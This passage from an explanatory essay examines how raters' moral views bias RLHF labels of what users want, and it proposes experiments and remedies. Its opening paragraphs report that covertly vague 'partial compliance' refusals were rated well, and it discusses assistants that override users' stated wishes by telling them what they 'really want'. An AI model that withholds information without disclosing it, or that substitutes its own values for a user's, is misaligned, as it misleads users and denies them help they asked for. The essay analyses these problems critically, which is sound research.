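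Flat refusals got the worst ratings. An explanation or a safer alternative helped somewhat, but participants responded best to "partial compliance", a reply with general information and nothing specific enough to act on. It lowered ratings on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. How well the reply matched participants' expectations mattered much more than the motive they had been given. Reward models, however, often ranked partial compliance below the other kinds of refusal.

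Partial compliance is hard to reconcile with an open rule. The study defines it as a deliberately vague reply that doesn't disclose that anything is being withheld, so participants may have liked it partly because they didn't realise it was a refusal. An assistant could give the same general information and say plainly that it was leaving something out, but the study did not test this. The participants were also playing roles, and someone who really needed an answer urgently might prefer a clear "no" so that she could look elsewhere.

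Less is known about second-guessing, and no experiment seems to have tested an assistant that tells people they really want something else. The closest evidence comes from the critical replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which challenged what people had done rather than what they wanted. People trusted the critical replies less than the flattering ones but were more willing to apologise after reading them. In one experiment, the team told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it affected their judgments just as much. B might therefore dislike an assistant that told her she really wanted to help her parents, and still be swayed by it.

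### Whose morality?

Hardly anyone would object to protecting C's former partner, but other questions about limits are more contentious, such as whether an assistant should help a teenager hide a loss of faith from religious parents. If raters' views settle such questions, a few dozen people may be deciding for millions. The roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT could have had this influence. Users didn't choose the raters and usually know nothing about them.

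Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has any authority simply because she is a rater. Philosophers have based authority on consent, fairness, useful results and democratic representation, and he doesn't think any of these gives her authority. The representative body in his authority model has a better claim, and he compares it to an agency that a government sets up and then leaves to make decisions independently.

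Even a representative group of raters can treat a minority unfairly. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another. But if most raters share a moral outlook, users with a different one could lose on family, sex and religion alike. Developers might then need to give more weight to raters from the minority.

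A representative panel also has to know that it is making a moral decision. If a developer asks it whether assistants should encourage people to support their parents, its answer is a rule that users can read and criticise. If the developer instead asks what B really wants, the panel's morals could have much the same effect, even though nobody has proposed a rule. B could argue against a rule, but she never sees the panel's label. And if the assistant tells her that family matters most to her and she objects, it may take her objection as a sign that she doesn't know herself well.

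## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

When a panel of raters decides that B really wants to help her parents, the label alone doesn't show whether B wants this or the raters think she should. A fairly ordinary experiment could distinguish these possibilities, using real users who have said what they want, raters who disagree about morality, and a few thousand judgments at most. Developers could also use it to test remedies, which is needed because most of the evidence for them comes from studies of hate speech, dress codes and harm ratings rather than judgments of what a user wants.

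### Real conflicts and their mirror images

The researcher would first recruit people who are torn between two courses of action, such as spending money on family or on travel, or staying near an ill brother or taking a job abroad. Each person writes the message they would send to an assistant, then says which option they endorse after thinking it over. Two weeks later, the researcher asks again. People who give the same answer twice supply the main first-party labels. People whose answers change show how often a user has no settled answer for a rater to find.

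An editor then writes a mirrored version of each message by swapping the two options. A message from someone who believes she should support her parents but feels pulled to travel becomes one from someone who believes she should travel but feels pulled to support her parents. The mirrored message has no real author, so nobody can say whether a label for it is correct. But both versions give equally strong evidence about the writer's mind, so comparing their labels shows whether raters treat the belief as what the writer really wants in one version and the pull as what she really wants in the other. The researcher could also look for real users whose conflicts mirror each other, like A and B. The researcher would then have the users' own answers, but their messages would never match exactly.

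The raters should include people on both sides of each moral question. Several days before the task, the researcher asks every rater three things:

- which option she thinks is morally better;
- which one she would choose for herself;
- how many out of 100 people with this conflict she thinks would put their parents first.

The measure of the gap follows the design of Ambuehl and colleagues. The panel should include many raters who approve of one option but would choose the other, so that researchers can distinguish moral asymmetry from projection. Each rater should see only one version of a message, because a rater who saw both might notice the similarity and make her answers match.

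### What the regression would show

The researcher can now estimate how much each factor contributes to a label:

chance that a rater answers "parents" = σ(a + b × user's answer + c × rater's approval + d × rater's own choice + e × rater's estimate)

σ is again the logistic function. The user's answer is 1 if she endorses supporting her parents and 0 if she endorses travelling. The rater's approval runs from −1 (travelling is better) to +1 (supporting parents is better), and the rater's own choice and estimate are also coded so that higher numbers favour supporting parents. The coefficients measure how closely labels follow what users say (*b*), the effect of moral approval (*c*), projection (*d*), and the effect of the rater's belief about how common the value is (*e*).

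Psychologists already use a regression of this kind, the Truth and Bias Model, to study how well people read one another. *Love Lost in Translation* describes how it separates accuracy, a general tendency to guess too high or too low, and the assumption that the other person feels as the judge does. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* uses the model to compare people's judgments of a partner's emotions during a discussion with the partner's own reports and with the judges' own emotions. *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* applies it to outside observers of a conversation, who are more like raters. These studies concern feelings, so the term for moral approval would be new.

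A positive *c* in the first regression would not be enough. Perhaps the options that raters approve of most strongly are also the ones that users describe with most conviction, and a simple yes-or-no record of the user's answer would miss this. The researcher should therefore hold the item fixed by giving each message its own constant:

chance that a rater answers "parents" = σ(message's own constant + c × rater's approval + d × rater's own choice + e × rater's estimate)

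The constant absorbs everything about the message, including the user's answer, so *b* drops out. The regression now compares only raters who read the same message. If those who approve of supporting parents answer "parents" more often than those who approve of travelling, nothing in the message can explain the difference. Some of the raters must also be wrong, because they gave different answers about the same woman.

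Caution is still necessary because raters who approve of an option may also know more people who value it. Including the rater's estimate helps, but the estimate may itself be wishful thinking. The researcher should report *c* with and without the estimate, and compare the estimates with what users actually said. If *c* disappears once the estimate is included, and the estimates are accurate, raters are probably using a reasonable prior. If the estimates lean toward whatever each rater approves of, the bias enters earlier, when raters make those estimates.

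The fixed-item regression shows how far raters on the two sides differ, but not which side is closer to the user. If every rater approves of the same option, it can't estimate *c* at all, and the researcher has to go back to the users' answers and the mirrored messages. Raters who are right about 90% of users like A and 40% of users like B share a lean toward parents, even if they all agree about what is good.

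### Three questions about one message

Raters should answer separate questions about what the user wants, whether it is good, and which reply is better. For example, if a user has said that on reflection she wants to travel, a rater comparing a trip plan with a suggestion to send the money home would judge what she wants separately from whether travelling is good and which reply is better.

| Rater | What does she want? | Is the trip a good use of the money? | Which reply is better? |
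|---|---|---|---|
| Reads B correctly and goes by her wishes | Travel | Yes or no | The trip plan |
| Applies a moral penalty | Travel | No | The transfer |
| Shows moral asymmetry | Parents | No | The transfer |

The usual preference label records only the last column, where the moral penalty and the asymmetry look the same. With all three answers, the researcher can run another regression that predicts the preferred reply from both the rater's approval and what the rater thinks B wants. If approval still predicts the preferred reply after controlling for the perceived want, raters are marking replies down for reasons other than misreading B. Asking raters whether the trip would be good *for B* would then help separate disapproval from concern for B's welfare.

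People may also adjust one answer to fit another. A rater who has just chosen the transfer might justify her choice by saying that B wants it. Asking her what B wants before she chooses, or on a different day, would reduce this risk. Newman and colleagues faced the same problem when participants rated Jim's true self after saying what he valued.

### How many judgments it would take

Suppose raters who approve of supporting parents answer "parents" 60% of the time, and raters who approve of travelling do so 50% of the time for the same messages. A standard formula gives the number of independent judgments needed in each group:

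(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Smaller differences require many more judgments, about 1,560 per group to detect 55% against 50%.

These figures apply only if every judgment comes from a different person. In practice each rater would label many messages, and her answers would tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. If each rater labels 20 messages and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group would need about 1,120 judgments, or 56 raters with 20 messages each. The study should also cover dozens of different conflicts, since a result from five messages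 about bonuses might depend more on the topic than on the raters.

### Agreement among raters with the same bias

Developers usually check labels by measuring how often raters agree, but this can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. As an extreme example, suppose half the users in a dataset endorse supporting their parents and half endorse travelling, but each rater picks the reply about parents 95% of the time, whatever the user wrote. Two raters will agree on 90.5% of comparisons (0.95² + 0.05²). The form shows the replies in random order, so the reply about parents comes first half the time, and raters who picked at random would agree on 50%. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.905 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.81, which most developers would be very happy with. Yet the raters have ignored what users said and are right about only half of them.

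Raters' working conditions could create another shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* presents the hypothesis that raters who spend long periods on distressing material come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. In an illustrative calculation, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much independent information as about 48 unconnected raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure precisely but doesn't change the average shift in the labels.

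The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety questions, and collect at least five replies to each. It would then measure features such as how soon a reply validates the user's feelings and how much it validates compared with redirecting the user to other help. A pilot would try these measures on three training stages of one open model.

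The proposal contains no rater data, and the pilot can't show whether raters caused any pattern it finds. Testing the most important prediction, that a rater's preferences shift as her exposure grows, requires developers' private records. But the researcher could easily randomise the order of messages in the bias experiment and record the time of each label. She could then see whether raters who have just read several accounts of abuse become quicker to find bad motives in an ambiguous request.

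### Raters who change their answers

Repeating some questions would show how consistent a rater's labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency in PRISM, where people rated replies, and PluriHarms, where they rated harm. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one person scored similar material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs, and the typical PluriHarms rater on more than a third.

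One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, probably because they had no real preference about a greeting. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have thought it was balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped 25 with the greeting example and 14 with the Kanye West example. This grouping depends on the researchers' own interpretation.

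The wording of a request also affected harm ratings. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. For pairs of prompts judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. But there were only three such pairs, and one researcher had decided which prompts were equivalent.

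Removing inconsistent raters can shift a panel's moral judgments. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave lower harm ratings, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. A developer who kept only the consistent half would therefore get a stricter panel. In a simulation with panels of five, the majority verdict on harm changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

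This filter might remove some of the more discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied within one type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across a random selection of prompts. A rater who sees a large difference between mild and severe cases of the same harm would score as inconsistent, even if she would repeat every rating exactly.

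Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, education, politics and religion hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. For moral asymmetry, developers can best use repeated questions to identify labels that carry little information. The questions won't reveal a steady bias, because a rater who has one will answer the same way each time.

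### Asking the users

The most direct remedy is to ask users what they want instead of having raters guess, and this is feasible on a large scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how the Community Alignment dataset gathered preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Participants compared replies to prewritten prompts, then to prompts they wrote themselves. Only the comparisons on their own prompts record a user's view of a reply she asked for, because on the prewritten prompts participants were still rating replies to someone else's words.

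Users' ratings may depend on when developers ask for them. A user who rates advice about a trip immediately remembers what she meant, but she may reward flattery or whatever suits her mood. Weeks later, she knows whether she regrets the trip, but she may have forgotten what she wanted and may judge the advice by how the trip turned out. Developers could ask at both points and learn from the difference. Many people won't reply to the later question, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Asking later also requires developers to keep a link between a person and a private conversation, which some users would reasonably refuse.

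Developers could survey about 400 randomly chosen users who have the same kind of conflict and estimate the share who put their parents first to within about five percentage points. Raters could then start from that estimate instead of their own impression of what most people value. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show which users differ from the majority.

Telling raters to imagine themselves as the user is easier, but it did not make people more accurate in experiments by Eyal and colleagues. Using the conversation to describe the user before judging a reply is more promising, because it improved AI judges' accuracy in UXBench. Neither result comes from a test of moral bias.

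### Separating facts from judgments

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers can learn what raters think is wrong by asking them about the facts and then applying a rule. It used rules about clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, with 2,000 images or texts for each. For every item, 20 people said whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal. Another 20 read a rule against those features and said whether the item broke it.

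People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Judgments differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify. Giving the first group some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. People judging the rule may have been more reluctant to find a violation in close cases, because a mistake could harm someone.

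The choice of question also affected models trained on the labels. Those trained on factual labels were worse at predicting people's judgments of violations and predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was equivalent to that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or throwing away at least half the data.

This is good evidence that developers shouldn't treat raters' answers to one question as answers to another. Raters should separately answer each question the assistant has to answer, such as what a user wants or whether to help. Then a rater who thinks B's trip is selfish has no reason to record that B doesn't want it.

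The study by Balagopalan and colleagues isn't evidence that separate questions would remove moral asymmetry, because they deliberately left out features that depended on someone's intentions or other mental states. A rater who sincerely believes that B wants to help her parents will give that answer to even the clearest factual question. Separate questions should work best against the moral penalty, because they give the rater somewhere else to record her disapproval. They take some extra time for each message, although the rater only has to read it once. The order of the questions may not matter much, at least for simple rules, since Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference when they changed whether people judged the violation before or after the features.

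Changing the rating form can change the labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 examples from Anthropic's preference data in two ways, by scoring each reply separately and by choosing between the pair. Agreement between raters was similar for both methods. But the preference implied by a person's separate scores matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Some people may have changed their minds between sessions. Still, a researcher measuring bias in a developer's labels should use that developer's form.

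### Whether raters should use their own beliefs

Researchers can also state in the instructions whether raters' own views are welcome. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call an approach *descriptive* if raters are invited to express their own beliefs and *prescriptive* if they are asked to apply a single belief set out in guidelines. They divided 60 British raters into three groups, who all judged the same 200 Twitter posts.

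| What raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal feelings about whether a post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria for hate speech and a request to disregard their feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters agreed much more when they were given detailed criteria, while a brief definition had no measurable effect. The detailed criteria came with a request to set feelings aside, which the brief definition lacked, so the experiment can't show how much that request contributed. The posts were difficult ones on which earlier raters had disagreed, so agreement had plenty of room to improve.

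A developer could write similar guidelines for judging what users want. Raters might be required to accept a user's statement that she has thought a decision over, to infer a hidden wish only if something in the message supports it, and to ignore whether they would make the same choice. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds a useful check by having raters record the guideline they relied on for each item. A rater who labels B's want as "parents" would have to cite a rule that justifies the label, and might not find one.

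Guidelines take a lot of work to write and learn, and they can't cover every message. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it. A more serious problem is that guidelines can lead raters to agree on the wrong answer. If a developer told raters to assume that anyone who mentions her parents wants to support them, kappa would rise and B would be worse off. But because the assumption would be in writing, someone could object to it.

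Raters also need a way to say that a message doesn't contain enough information. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev let raters choose neither reply, and the raters did so 20% of the time. For messages like B's, the form should offer "I can't tell" and "she wants both" as separate answers.

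A "can't tell" option is easy to add, but raters could use it to avoid hard work, or use it selectively. Someone who approves of filial duty might write "parents" for A and "can't tell" for B, although both messages are equally clear. A researcher who discarded the uncertain answers would miss this bias, so the analysis should check whether a rater's approval predicts when she answers "can't tell".

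### Choosing raters by their morals

Developers might recruit raters with opposing morals so that their biases partly offset each other, or match each user with raters who share her outlook. A mixed panel is easier to arrange, because the developer needs to know only the raters' views. It also makes a shared bias easier to notice, since people on different sides will disagree about users like B. But if the panel is evenly split and its members hold strong views, its labels may barely reflect the user.

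Representing a population properly is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that each item needs dozens, if not hundreds, of raters, and mention a toxicity study that collected labels from 641 people for only 15 examples. A developer with millions of comparisons could afford this only for a small set of difficult cases.

Matching raters to users is more likely to help when a user's wishes depend on experiences that outsiders seldom understand. However, the developer has to know the user's values before choosing a rater, and would often have to guess those too. Demographic matching is a poor substitute, because in the study by Li and colleagues it only slightly improved strangers' readings of social media posts. Matching on one moral trait may not be enough either. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) estimates how readily each rater sees particular moral concerns in a text, and some raters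 with similar tendencies on care had opposite tendencies on fairness.

### Modelling raters' values

Developers can try to account for raters' values in the model instead of changing who labels the data. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group labels by the reasons raters give, by an established list of values, or by raters' demographics. Their model learns a separate adjustment for each group, intended to make its predicted probabilities match how often that group gives each label.

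The gains on preference data were small. On HH-RLHF, the model correctly predicted raters' choices 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that ignored value groups. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average slope of 1.00 (the ideal) instead of 1.13. The groups in that test were based on values an earlier audit had found in the text, not on measurements of the raters' own morals. The improvement was larger on chatbot conversations labelled for safety, where the groups were based on raters' demographics. The score there rose from 0.66 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

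Parappan and Henao calibrate the model to raters, not to users. A perfectly calibrated model could correctly predict that raters who admire filial duty will label B "parents" 90% of the time, even if that label is wrong for B. Someone also has to specify which value group's answer the model should predict. If the developer picks a group for B based on her background, the developer is again guessing what she values.

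Modelling could do more if combined with the proposed experiment. In the earlier example, the biased raters' choices gave the transfer a lead of +0.5, although B's own preference was −0.5. If the experiment showed that approval had added 1, the developer could subtract it. The correction would still require answers from some users. It would also go wrong if approval had a stronger effect on questions about family than on questions about work, so the developer would have to test the correction on each kind of request.

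### Letting the assistant ask

Unlike a rater, an assistant in conversation with B can ask her what she wants instead of guessing. When one partner in a couple asked the other about specific opinions, the asker's predictions improved considerably. However, the extra turn may irritate someone who thought her request was already clear.

Whether a question is worth the trouble depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong. If an assistant is 57% sure that B puts her parents first, a plan based on that guess has a 43% chance of being wrong. Asking is then worthwhile if a wrong plan would bother B more than about 2.3 times as much as the question would. If B has explained herself clearly enough to reduce the risk of error to 17%, a wrong plan would have to bother her about six times as much. When planning is quick, the assistant might do better to set out both options and let her choose.

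Developers would have to train assistants to ask clarifying questions, and ordinary preference labels may discourage this, since the HH-RLHF raters favoured direct advice over such questions. Those raters compared single replies, so they never saw how the user would have answered a question or how much the next reply might have improved. Users could instead rate the whole conversation once they have the finished plan. A good question would then get credit for the better answer it led to, but these ratings would cost more than comparing two replies, and more things besides the question could affect them.

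Questions can carry a moral bias too. An assistant might ask B whether she would like to set something aside for her parents, but never ask A whether she would like to keep something for a holiday. A developer could test a finished assistant for this bias without raters by sending both versions of the mirrored messages many times and counting how often the assistant asks about the other option, recommends it, or tells the user that it is what she really wants.
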